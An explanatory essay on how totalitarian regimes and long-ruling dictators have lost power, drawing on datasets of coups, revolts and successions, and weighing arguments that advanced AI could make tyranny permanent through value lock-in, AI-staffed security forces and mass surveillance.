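# How totalitarian regimes end, and whether AI could make them permanent

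## Totalitarian rule and how dictators have lost power

An autocracy, or dictatorship, is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free elections. A totalitarian state is the most extreme kind of autocracy. It tries to control all of social life, including private belief, through ideology, surveillance and terror. The usual examples are Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea under the Kim family.

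No totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. Foreign armies conquered several, the Soviet Union collapsed after its own leaders tried to reform it, and in Romania a crowd and a mutinous army overthrew the regime within days. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it could prevent all of these endings, since machines can watch everybody and do not mutiny or grow old. Others expect AI to replace dictators' old problems with new ones. Both arguments depend on how dictators have lost power so far. A fair amount of evidence exists on this, but most of it comes from ordinary autocracies and very little from totalitarian ones.

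### Kinds of autocracy, and what it means for one to end

Citizens of an autocracy may be able to vote, but under the definition that the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz use in *How Dictatorships Work*, they lack a fair and reasonably competitive election over who makes policy. Because so many dictators stage elections, they count a dictatorship as ended by an election only when the incumbent's side loses and the winner takes office. Hungarian voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026, after 16 years, and according to *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, it is not unusual for would-be autocrats to lose elections. But these defeats reveal little about rulers who have made it impossible for voters to remove them, which Orbán never managed to do.

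Totalitarianism is harder to define. Hannah Arendt, the German-American philosopher, argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that its essence was terror in the service of an ideology, used on people whom the regime had isolated from one another. She was describing Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union almost exclusively. Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski's *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956) instead listed six features: an official ideology, a single mass party (usually led by one man), a police force that uses terror, a monopoly on mass communication, a monopoly on weapons, and central direction of the economy.

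Juan Linz, a Spanish political scientist who had studied Franco's Spain, asked instead how much independent power a regime tolerates. An authoritarian ruler like Franco lets the church, the army and business keep some independence, is guided by a mentality more than a doctrine, and is content if people stay out of politics. A totalitarian ruler allows only one centre of power and makes people join meetings, youth leagues and parades. Linz did not think terror was essential, so by his definition a regime could kill fewer people and remain totalitarian. How long totalitarian regimes last therefore depends on the definition used. By Arendt's standard, Soviet totalitarianism covered roughly the two decades before Stalin's death in 1953, while by a looser one it lasted as long as the party's rule.

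A personalist ruler is a dictator who holds power personally instead of sharing it with a party committee, a junta or a royal family. Such a ruler may or may not be totalitarian. Stalin was both personalist and totalitarian after the purges of the 1930s, while Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire was only personalist. Leonid Brezhnev was not personalist, because he ran the Soviet Union through a committee of colleagues.

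The claim that a dictatorship "ended" is also somewhat ambiguous. It can mean that a leader lost office while the regime survived, that another autocracy replaced the regime, or that the country stopped being autocratic. Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish these events in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014). They define a regime as the basic rules, formal or informal, that determine which group leaders come from and who has a say in policy. In their example, Iran's Pahlavi monarchy remained the same regime when power passed from father to son. The 1979 revolution destroyed the monarchy and clerics set up a new regime with a new elite, but Iran stayed autocratic throughout.

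### How long totalitarian regimes have lasted

On a fairly generous definition, and counting whole regimes instead of single rulers, the best-known cases range from under four years to 78.

| Regime | In power | How it ended, or its state in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy | 1922–1943 (21 years) | Allied invasion; the king then dismissed Mussolini |
| Soviet Union | 1922–1991 (69 years) | Reform from above, a failed coup by hardliners, dissolution |
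| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 (12 years) | Allied conquest |
| Communist Romania | 1947–1989 (42 years) | Uprising; the army stopped shooting |
| North Korea | since 1948 (78 years) | Standing |
| Communist China | since 1949 (77 years) | Standing |
| Communist Cuba | since 1959 (67 years) | Standing |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–1979 (under 4 years) | Vietnamese invasion |
| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 1979–2003 (24 years) | American-led invasion |

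Several of these entries are debatable. Many scholars would end China's totalitarian period at Mao's death in 1976 and call what followed authoritarian. Counting the Soviet Union from the Bolshevik takeover in 1917, rather than its formal founding in 1922, would bring its total to 74 years. Iraq and Ba'athist Syria appear on only some lists of totalitarian regimes. *Give The People What They Want* (Gumbel, 2026) counts 53 years of Assad rule in Syria, which ended when rebels took Damascus in December 2024.

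The surviving regimes show no outward sign of imminent collapse. Kim Jong Un returned on 4 December 2026 from a four-day state visit to China and talks with Xi Jinping (Zwirko, *Kim Jong Un returns to North Korea after four-day state visit*, 2026). In late November, Miguel Díaz-Canel was still Cuba's president and party first secretary. He told the labour ministry that month that it could not be a spectator of economic reform, according to the state outlet Cubadebate (*Presidente cubano califica al ministerio de Trabajo y Seguridad Social*, 2026).

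Foreign armies ended four of the six fallen regimes in the table. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also lists Imperial Japan among the regimes that lost power when they lost their wars. Italy is a mixed case, because Mussolini's own Grand Council voted against him two weeks after Allied troops landed in Sicily. The four-in-six share is weak evidence, because these are famous cases and adding the rest of communist Eastern Europe would lower it. Still, the larger datasets show that invasion rarely removes ordinary dictators.

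### Who removes dictators

Mass protest sometimes brings down a dictator, as popular accounts usually suggest. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots elsewhere in Romania. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force. Within three days soldiers had arrested him, and after a summary trial they shot him and his wife.

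Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), tells that story in order to show how unrepresentative it is. He collected all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. For 303 of them he could establish what had happened:

- Regime insiders removed 205 (68 percent).
- Popular uprisings removed 32 (11 percent).
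- Another 30 (10 percent) stepped down under public pressure to democratize.
- Assassins killed 20 (7 percent).
- Foreign intervention removed 16 (5 percent).

Insiders still removed far more dictators than any other group did when Svolik excludes leaders who lasted less than a year, so the result does not depend on leaders who fell soon after taking power.

The 68 percent, though, is a share of forced exits only. To focus on cases in which the ruler most plausibly went against his will, Svolik left out leaders who died naturally in office and handovers that followed the rules, whether through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. He also uses "coup" broadly, for any forced removal by someone inside the regime, soldier or civilian. His coups include both the overthrow of Kwame Nkrumah by army officers in Ghana in 1966 and the removal of Nikita Khrushchev by party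 colleagues in 1964. Geddes and colleagues use the word only for overthrow by the regime's own military. Classifying exits also takes judgement. Svolik is surely right to call Khrushchev's removal a coup, but a stricter reader of the rules could have left it out because the Central Committee formally voted to release him from his posts.

Other datasets give similar figures when they count a similar set of exits. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* reports that coups account for 246 (65.8 percent) of the 374 irregular exits in Archigos, a widely used dataset of political leaders. It also cites a finding by Frantz and Stein that coups make up about a third of all exits from office in autocracies when regular departures are included. Coups are still the most common single route by that measure.

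*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines authoritarian leaders who governed for 20 years or more. The sample comes from the 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes, excluding monarchies, in power at some point between 1992 and 2019. Of these long rulers, 31 percent died in office, revolts ousted 24 percent, and coups ousted only 10 percent. Among the personalists in this group, death accounted for 40 percent of exits, protest for 20 percent and civil war for 13 percent, and coups were even rarer than among long rulers as a whole. Among personalists aged 65 or over, half died in office. Personalists who were past 65 and had already served 20 years ended up ruling for an average of 36 years.

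These groups are small. Judging by the percentages, there could be as few as 29 long-serving rulers and 15 personalists. In that case, there were three coups, and six personalists died in office. One more coup would have raised the coup percentage noticeably but left it far below 68 percent.

### Why the two pictures differ

Part of the gap arises because one count includes natural deaths and the other does not. But even without the deaths, coups make up only about one exit in seven in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figures for all long rulers. Definitions explain some of the rest. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count a coup only where insiders act without mass mobilization, so if generals abandon a ruler because of mass protests, they attribute his fall to protest. Some of the protest cases therefore also involved a coup, since, as they note, it is usually the security elite who finally refuse to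 protect the leader or step in to remove him.

How autocrats lose power also depends on the period. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, an earlier essay by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, found that almost half of all autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s lost it to a military coup, but less than 10 percent did in the decade before 2012. Over roughly the same period, the share who left amid revolt rose from 4 to 12 percent. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the decline in coups partly to the disappearance of military regimes, where a coup is the normal way to change the leader (coups removed two of the three leaders of Argentina's junta of 1966–1973), and partly to Western governments that began to suspend aid after coups. Svolik's data are mostly from the Cold War, while the 2022 figures begin after it.

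Neither count includes the series of coups in West Africa that began in 2020. Lists of coups cover later years. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis, cites 245 coup-related removals between 1950 and 2024 from the list that Powell and Thyne maintain. *Bjørnskov-Rode regime data version 6.1* (Bjørnskov and Rode, 2025) covers regimes and coups, including failed coups, in 192 sovereign countries through 2024. These lists do not compare coups with deaths, revolts and invasions, and the 2022 figures are the most recent useful ones for that comparison.

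The main explanation is probably that dictators whose colleagues can overthrow them tend to fall early, so those still in power after 20 years are disproportionately the ones whose colleagues can't. Svolik uses the term "established autocrat" for a dictator so strong that his allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove him. When established autocrats lose power, the cause usually lies outside the inner circle. Svolik's examples are Saddam Hussein (foreign occupation), Muammar Gaddafi (an uprising) and Stalin (a stroke). Svolik opened his book by asking how Bashar al-Assad, who became president in 2000, could best stay in power. Assad ruled for 24 years, until an insurgency drove him out.

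A totalitarian ruler at the height of his power resembles the men in the 2022 sample much more than the average ruler on Svolik's list. Stalin, Mao, Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il all died in office, and Fidel Castro retired after half a century. *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, a study of leadership changes outside democracies, found that leaders who overthrow an entire regime are also substantially less likely to lose office by force than those who rise through normal succession or a reshuffle at the top. The paper's explanation is that victory has already shown potential rivals how strong the new leader's supporters are. Lenin, Mao, Castro and Pol Pot all took power by overthrowing a regime, while Hitler and Mussolini were appointed to office and built up their power from there.

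The resemblance is limited, because most of the long rulers after 1992, such as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe and Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso, never controlled their societies as fully as Stalin did. It also applies only to dominant dictators, not to everyone who leads a totalitarian party. The Soviet Union had eight leaders in its 69 years. Stalin died of natural causes after 26 years in power and Brezhnev after 18, but colleagues pushed out Georgy Malenkov after about two years and Khrushchev after nine. When a dictator dies, his party may return to the first pattern Svolik describes, in which insiders are the main danger to the new leader.

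Protest may also have become a weaker threat than the 2022 figures imply. *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (Rudolfsen and Dahl 2026, in allAfrica) describes a new study by Rudolfsen, Dahl and two colleagues of autocracies from 1900 to 2019, which allows the effect of mass protest to vary over time. The study defines mass protest as a sustained, organised campaign of more than 1,000 people who aim to change the regime or remove its leader. Before 1980, such campaigns made rulers more likely to fall, but democracy did not reliably follow. For example, Ethiopians helped to bring down Haile Selassie in 1974 and got a military dictatorship. Between the early 1980s and the Arab Spring of 2011, the campaigns were strongly associated with both the fall of regimes and democracy afterwards. From the Arab Spring through 2019, the association with regime collapse also disappears.

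The decline does not depend on a few cases. About ten of the failed campaigns after 2010 would have had to end in democracy to cancel much of it. Rudolfsen and Dahl say they do not know the cause, and trends in the campaigns' size, their leadership and the level of repression do not match the decline, at least on the crude measures available. Most of the revolts in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's sample date from the years when campaigns succeeded more often, so a long-ruling dictator in 2026 may have somewhat less to fear from mass protest than the 24 percent figure suggests, though protests did force Madagascar's president to flee in October 2025.

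### A ruler's fall and a regime's fall

These counts all cover leaders, but permanence depends on regimes, which are considerably more durable than their leaders. Geddes and colleagues identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people, and recorded when each began, when it ended and how. About half the time, the regime survived the dictator's fall. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, half the average lifespan of a regime, so a researcher who treats changes of leader as changes of regime will underestimate the durability of autocracy by about 50 percent.

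It is also a mistake to count a regime as over only when democracy replaces it. This treats successive dictatorships as one, as in Iran, and raises the median lifespan from 14 years to 28. More than half of the regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy.

Whether a regime outlasts its leader depends on the kind of dictatorship. Personalist regimes tend to fall with their rulers. In military regimes, insiders or opponents oust the leader at a rate of 16 to 20 percent a year, while the regime itself falls at a rate of about 13 percent. Monarchs fall at about 5 percent a year and monarchies at about 2 percent. The gap between these rates is even wider in ruling-party dictatorships than in monarchies, and most totalitarian states have had a ruling party. The Soviet Union changed leaders seven times, and the Communist Party stayed in power each time. It lost power only in 1991,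 under the eighth leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

The yearly figures are hazard rates, meaning the chance that a regime ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the hazard *h* stayed constant, the chance of surviving *t* years would be (1 − *h*)^*t*. At the military regimes' 13 percent, half would be gone in five years. At the monarchies' 2 percent, a regime would have about a 13 percent chance of lasting a century and roughly one chance in 600 million of lasting a thousand years. Even odds of lasting a thousand years would require a constant hazard of about 0.07 percent a year, nearly thirty times lower than that of monarchies, the most durable kind of autocracy in the data. Real hazards rise and fall, so this is only a rough guide to how much AI would have to lower them.

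It is hard to establish whether totalitarian regimes start with a lower risk of ending than other autocracies, because there are so few of them. The closest available sample is the communist countries, though not all of them were totalitarian by 1988. Geddes and colleagues count 16 in that year. Within a few years, five of them, including the Soviet Union and East Germany, had ceased to exist as states, and Afghanistan had broken up among warlords. Five more became democracies. The party kept power in the remaining five, which include China, North Korea, Cuba and Vietnam. Cubadebate's *Partidos de Cuba y Vietnam intercambian experiencias sobre procesos de transformación* (2026) reports that a delegation from Vietnam's party was in Havana in November 2026 to exchange experiences of ideological work.

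Eleven of the 16 totalitarian regimes failed, but this failure rate is of limited use because nearly all of the failures came between 1989 and 1992, after Moscow stopped propping up its allies. They are closer to one event than to eleven independent ones. No totalitarian regime has reached its eightieth year, so any estimate of how likely one is to fall after that age is an extrapolation from other kinds of dictatorship.

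## The argument that AI could make tyranny permanent

No totalitarian regime has reached its eightieth year. Such regimes may have some flaw that eventually brings them down, or the known ones may have had bad luck and made avoidable mistakes, in which case a later ruler with better tools could succeed. The economist Bryan Caplan posed this choice in a 2005 blog post on Econlib. Most people who now worry about the second possibility expect AI to provide those tools.

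### From Caplan to the present argument

The post previewed Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophic risks. In his account, totalitarian regimes either lost a war or softened after a leader's death, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev. Successors softened the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries lived better. A regime could try to prevent this by isolating its future leaders from the world, but it would then fall behind its rivals, a problem Caplan called the totalitarian dilemma. The dilemma disappears once no free countries are left to envy or fear, so he saw two great dangers in movement towards a world government and technology that helps a regime with succession.

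On Econlib (2008), Caplan repeated the chapter's estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. 80,000 Hours also quotes his conditional estimates, which are 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. Cheap genetic screening for personality would change the figure much less, to 3 percent if parents stay free to choose and 10 percent under extensive government regulation. These are all guesses, but they show Caplan worried far more about political unification than about any single invention.

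Later writers focused on AI. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, especially if it led to digital people, or minds that run as software. Ageing, population change and natural events would then matter much less. But he listed this among the weakest points in his larger case for the century's importance, and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

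Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) made a much more detailed case. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Stephen Clare then applied the idea to dictators in the 2024 version of the 80,000 Hours profile on stable totalitarianism, meaning a totalitarian regime that lasts many centuries or longer. He names three forces that ended past regimes (external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem) and argues that AI might counter each of them.

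Clare's rough estimate for the next century multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The product is about 0.3 percent. Caplan's estimate is 5 percent, but he allowed ten centuries for the regime to emerge. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent a century, which is much closer to Clare's estimate. The two men used different methods, and neither had much data.

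The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events within the lifetimes of people alive today are reasonably likely to fix important features of the very long-term future. Permanent dictatorship is only one of the possibilities he considers.

### The premises

These authors differ in emphasis, but the case that AI could make tyranny permanent comes down to four premises:

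1. Past tyrannies ended from a short list of causes: defeat in war, removal by insiders, revolts that soldiers would not put down, the death of a ruler followed by a change of course, and economic decay.
2. Each of these causes worked through human beings who died or turned disloyal, or through rivals outside the regime's control.
3. AGI could remove each cause. It could do the work of officials, soldiers and police without dying or defecting, and it could give one regime so large a lead that no outside rival remained a threat.
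4. Nothing else would end a regime that had removed these causes.

If all four are true, a tyranny with the right AI systems could last indefinitely.

The historical record supports the short list fairly well, but it gives almost no support to the claim that nothing else would end such a regime. Every totalitarian state so far has been young, so no one could have observed a cause of collapse that takes three centuries to develop.

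Finnveden and colleagues list past causes of instability, without claiming the list is complete, to show that past instability is weak evidence against future stability. One slow cause on the list is that new technology can favour new values. Farming probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Counts of coups and revolts miss this cause, because no dataset would record farming or the printing press as the reason a particular ruler fell. Finnveden and colleagues expect this cause to disappear once society has invented all the major technologies. It could disappear sooner if one group were so dominant that no invention could help a weak faction overtake it.

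### What "lock-in" means

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on existential risk, uses "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues find this definition hard to apply because it requires deciding whose ability to make changes counts. An AI system built to dislike a certain change might be able to make it but never do so. Similarly, an immortal dictator could be able to free the country but never choose to.

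They define lock-in by predictability instead. A feature of the future is locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. An observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations could by then predict the outcome with some confidence. Human extinction is a lock-in event on this definition, and so is "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before and is very unlikely to adopt others. The economist Robin Hanson, who disagrees with MacAskill on the subject, describes value lock-in more simply in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022), as the time when the values that control actions stop changing.

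A regime can survive without locking in its values. China's Communist Party has held power since 1949, but it abandoned Mao's economic policies after he died. Lock-in also need not be tyrannical, since the same methods could protect elections or a ban on certain weapons. MacAskill is wary even of benevolent lock-in, arguing in an interview with Wiblin (2026) that people who try to lock in today's best guesses may preserve errors that nobody can yet see.

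### How *AGI and Lock-in* makes its case

The first of the argument's three steps is that an institution could store its values for millions of years without losing any detail. Later readers of a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about new problems. An institution with AGI could store an entire mind that understands the founders' intentions, then run a new copy whenever a hard case arises.

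Digital copies also need not decay. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of corruption before the next repair. With a majority vote among three copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03 percent, and with five it is about 0.001 percent. This only works if the errors are independent, and a single disaster, such as a meteor strike, could destroy every copy in a building. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the world, so that only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

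The next step is to have AI systems carry out those values. Human servants have desires of their own, such as survival and status. Finnveden and colleagues think designers could eventually make AI systems more single-minded, test them in simulated crises and inspect their internal workings. All of this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to build AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. They say nobody has a solution yet, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could ban less obedient competitors. This would let it use slow, expensive methods.

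Even with perfect storage, a working AI system may change its goals as it learns. The paper proposes resetting systems often, having less-exposed copies supervise them, and putting important decisions to a vote among many copies. An institution determined to prevent drift could also forbid philosophical enquiry or even stop technological progress. The paper presents this step as less certain than the others and admits that it cannot rule out every source of drift.

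In the last step, the institution suppresses threats. The argument assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would then only need to stop others from having weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival institution of similar strength, or leaving for space without authorisation. It could mostly ignore dissent, since its essential workers would be machines that dissidents couldn't recruit.

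If necessary, a totalitarian regime could assign one AI watcher to every human. Renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost an estimated $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The regime could afford this only if computing became much cheaper. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At the fastest rate, a watcher would cost under $300 a year after one decade, while at the slowest it would take three decades to reach about $400.

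They conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years and plausibly trillions, and that alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt it. This is a claim about what is feasible, and it would hold even if nobody ever wanted to build such an institution. Their most explicit version also assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and arm it. A dictator who had to fight those powers would start from a much worse position.

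In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train a close imitation of it, then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that human goals are partly selfish, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. A regime run by copies of Stalin who each wanted to be in charge does not sound stable. The argument works better with AI systems that care about the regime and have no ambitions of their own.

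### Lasting longer and lasting forever

AI might make tyrannies last much longer without making any of them permanent. The hazard rates below are hypothetical and illustrate how far apart these outcomes are.

| Constant yearly risk of ending | Half have fallen after | Share lasting 100 years | Share lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
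| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 93% | About 50% |

Cutting a regime's yearly risk of collapse from 5 percent to 1 percent would be a historic achievement for dictators. Most people born under such a regime would probably die under it. But only about one such regime in 23,000 would last a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need a constant risk of about one in 1.4 million per year.

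The risk from natural disasters alone might exceed that. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give a civilisation even odds of lasting about 700,000 years if nothing else threatened it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that an AI civilisation would be harder to destroy than a human one, because it could run on nuclear or stored energy through years without sunlight.

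A constant rate may also be the wrong model. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, uses those to secure forty more, and so on. Its system doesn't have to be perfect at the start, as long as its security improves faster than the dangers to it grow.

Suppose a regime faces a continuous risk of falling of 5 percent a year in its first decade, and the risk halves each decade after that. Over all future time, the risk adds up to 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. The chance of surviving an accumulated risk *H* is e^(−*H*), so about 37 percent of such regimes never fall. If the risk declines smoothly at the same pace instead of dropping once a decade, the total is 0.72 and about 49 percent never fall. In the stepped version, well over half of the regimes that fall do so within ten years, so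 their opponents' best chance comes early.

This result depends on the risk falling towards zero. If it levels off at 0.1 percent a year, every regime eventually ends, with about half of the survivors falling every 700 years. But a regime that eventually falls can still last a very long time. MacAskill gives no probabilities for his doubling periods, but if a regime had, for example, a 95 percent chance of surviving each one, about 70 percent of such regimes would last more than a thousand years and 42 percent more than a million, although all of them would eventually fall.

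The historical evidence for a falling rate is ambiguous. Long-serving dictators seem less likely than new ones to be overthrown by their colleagues, but weak dictators tend to fall early, so the average risk would decline with time in office even if no individual ruler became safer. Escape velocity requires a regime to keep reducing its own risk, but the Soviet Union, for example, collapsed in its seventieth year.

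### Why removing one cause is not enough

Suppose a regime has a 5 percent risk of falling each year, with 3 percentage points coming from insiders, 1 from popular revolt and 1 from foreign war. If the ruler eliminates the danger from insiders, the risk drops to 2 percent, and half of such regimes fall within 34 years instead of 13.5. Eliminating revolt as well lowers the risk to 1 percent, but war alone would still end all but a tiny fraction of regimes within a thousand years. Whether a regime can be permanent therefore depends more on the largest remaining risk than on the risks the ruler has already dealt with.

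*AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators lose power for other reasons before they die of old age. Caplan, by contrast, thought that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. They could both be right, because Sandberg's figure is an average over all dictators, most of whom were never as secure as Stalin or Mao. It also measures time in office, whereas Caplan was interested in what the next leader did.

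The subtraction above also wrongly treats the causes as independent. In Romania the crowd mattered because the army stopped shooting, so a ruler whose soldiers never refused orders would have had much less to fear from the crowd too. On Caplan's account, foreign prosperity damaged regimes by changing what the next generation of leaders believed, so world conquest would remove both the foreign example and the change in belief it caused. But solving one problem can also make another worse. If a ruler never dies, ambitious subordinates can no longer wait to succeed him, and some may try to remove him.

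Dependence on AI would give a dictatorship's defences a common point of failure that no past dictatorship had. Twentieth-century secret policemen had different weaknesses from one another, but if the same kind of AI system guards the palace, watches the public and commands the army, a single flaw in it could expose the regime to several old dangers at once. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about destructive attacks, because a hack might cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but could not in a more divided one.

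### Objections to the whole inference

Some sceptics think that biology rules out permanent tyranny. As long as people reproduce, they evolve, and over thousands of generations any trait that helped them resist or exploit the regime would spread. A ruling family would change too, as its genes were reshuffled and some members married unwisely. Handing power to AI would not solve the problem. If the AI's goals and methods never changed, its subjects would eventually find its weak points, as parasites do with a host that cannot adapt. If it did adapt, its goals might change, and the tyranny would not be permanent.

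This argument works better against an eternal tyranny than against a very long one. A thousand years is only about forty human generations, which leaves little time for people to evolve ways to defeat surveillance and armed robots. A regime could also control who has children, or alter people's genes to make them docile. MacAskill goes further, expecting that the subjects of a post-AGI dictatorship would probably endorse it because somebody had designed them to. Arms races also don't always favour the oppressed. Animal bodies, for example, have suppressed rebellious cells such as cancer cells for hundreds of millions of years, imperfectly but well enough for animals to survive.

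The dilemma about adaptation is harder to answer. The natural reply is that an AI system could improve its methods while keeping its goals fixed, as a general can change tactics without changing sides. That would require goals that can be cleanly separated from everything else the system learns. Human values don't seem to be separable in this way, and *AGI and Lock-in* admits that AI values may not be either, so the biological objection rests on a weakness that the paper already acknowledges.

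Other sceptics appeal to history, in which every empire and official creed has changed or disappeared. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compared society to hot glass, which can take many shapes before it cools and sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is now relatively plastic, that people can shape its future values, and that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". MacAskill's 2025 paper answers the broader appeal to history by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

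A roulette ball stops because friction slows it down, so the comparison assumes that something will also bring social change to a stop, which is what he needs to prove. He suggests three things that could do this: the end of ageing, the end of major invention and the end of competition between states. These are at least specific predictions, but no past society met any of the three conditions, so neither past upheavals nor past stability can confirm or refute them.

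Technology is less certain to end competition than to control ageing or natural disasters. Karnofsky accepted that competition could keep societies changing even after the other two were under control. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his paper, similarly suggested that several immortal institutions with conflicting values might fight one another, and that natural selection would then determine which values survived. MacAskill's paper argues that competition could stop causing change if one power dominated all the others, or if defence became so much easier than attack that borders never moved again. He concedes that past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

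Finally, a regime that could last forever may never come into existence. Clare's estimate is low mainly because he gives an attempt at entrenchment only a 5 percent chance of success, a figure based partly on his expectation that the rest of the world would resist. *AGI and Lock-in* counters with the hazard-rate argument in reverse. If a civilisation has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will enter one eventually. At Clare's 0.3 percent per century, the chance of permanent tyranny would reach 50 percent after about 23,000 years. That calculation assumes the risk never declines. Free societies might reduce it, for instance by making it impossible for any one group to control all the AI systems that matter, though a society that reduced it reliably enough would have achieved a kind of lock-in itself.

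## The ruler's death and the choice of a successor

Every dictator so far has been mortal, and few have found a safe way to arrange their succession. A ruler who names an heir creates a rival, because officials begin to court the person who will soon control appointments, and an heir with enough followers may try to take power early. If the ruler names nobody, his supporters don't know who will protect them once he is gone, so they have reason to prepare for a fight or to back someone who can promise them a future while he is still alive.

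The problem gets worse as the ruler's health fails. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018) applies selectorate theory to it, in which supporters stay loyal because they expect further rewards. A visibly dying ruler can't promise many more, which is probably one reason dictators hide their illnesses.

### Heirs, named and unnamed

Mao chose several successors in turn. The first, Liu Shaoqi, was purged in the Cultural Revolution and died in detention in 1969. That year the party wrote the defence minister, Lin Biao, into its constitution as Mao's successor. Two years later Lin died in a plane crash while fleeing the country, and the party accused him of having plotted to kill Mao. Mao then settled on Hua Guofeng, who had few followers of his own. Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, Hua had arrested Mao's widow and her closest allies. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping, whom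 Mao had purged twice, had displaced Hua as the most powerful man in China.

Stalin named no successor, and in his last months he seemed to be preparing a purge of his oldest colleagues. After his stroke in March 1953, his guards were too frightened to enter his room for most of a day. His colleagues divided his offices among themselves, then arrested and shot the most feared of them, the police chief Lavrentiy Beria. Khrushchev outmanoeuvred the rest over the next few years.

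Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan tried to supervise his own succession. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he gave the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept ruling behind the scenes as chairman of the Security Council. As Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount, Tokayev used the mass protests of January 2022 to take the chairmanship from him and arrest some of his powerful allies, including the intelligence chief. The rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev.

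Even an unofficial heir can turn elites against a ruler. In November 2017 Robert Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to clear the way for his wife, Grace. The army forced Mugabe out that month and Mnangagwa replaced him, but the same party stayed in power. Many observers also trace the elite discontent that preceded Egypt's 2011 revolution to Hosni Mubarak's plan to hand the country to his son.

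North Korea is the main counterexample. Kim Il Sung spent about twenty years preparing his son Kim Jong Il, who took over in 1994 without an open struggle. Kim Jong Un had only about 15 months as the public heir before his father died in December 2011, yet he also kept control. He later had his uncle executed, and South Korean intelligence blames him for the murder of his half-brother. He has been showing his daughter to the public since 2022.

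The history of European monarchies may help explain why this can work. In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Rivals deposed fewer kings in states with primogeniture, or inheritance by the eldest son, than in states where nobles elected the king or the crown went to a brother. An eldest son is usually a generation younger than his father, so he has time to wait for the throne, while a brother of 60 has much less reason to be patient. The nobles also know who will be able to reward them later.

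Inheritance is harder to arrange in a state that claims to be a republic, because party officials and generals have to accept it. In Syria they did in 2000, when parliament lowered the minimum age for a president to 34, the age of the late president's son, Bashar al-Assad. The regime later fell under him, so an orderly handover doesn't guarantee a capable heir.

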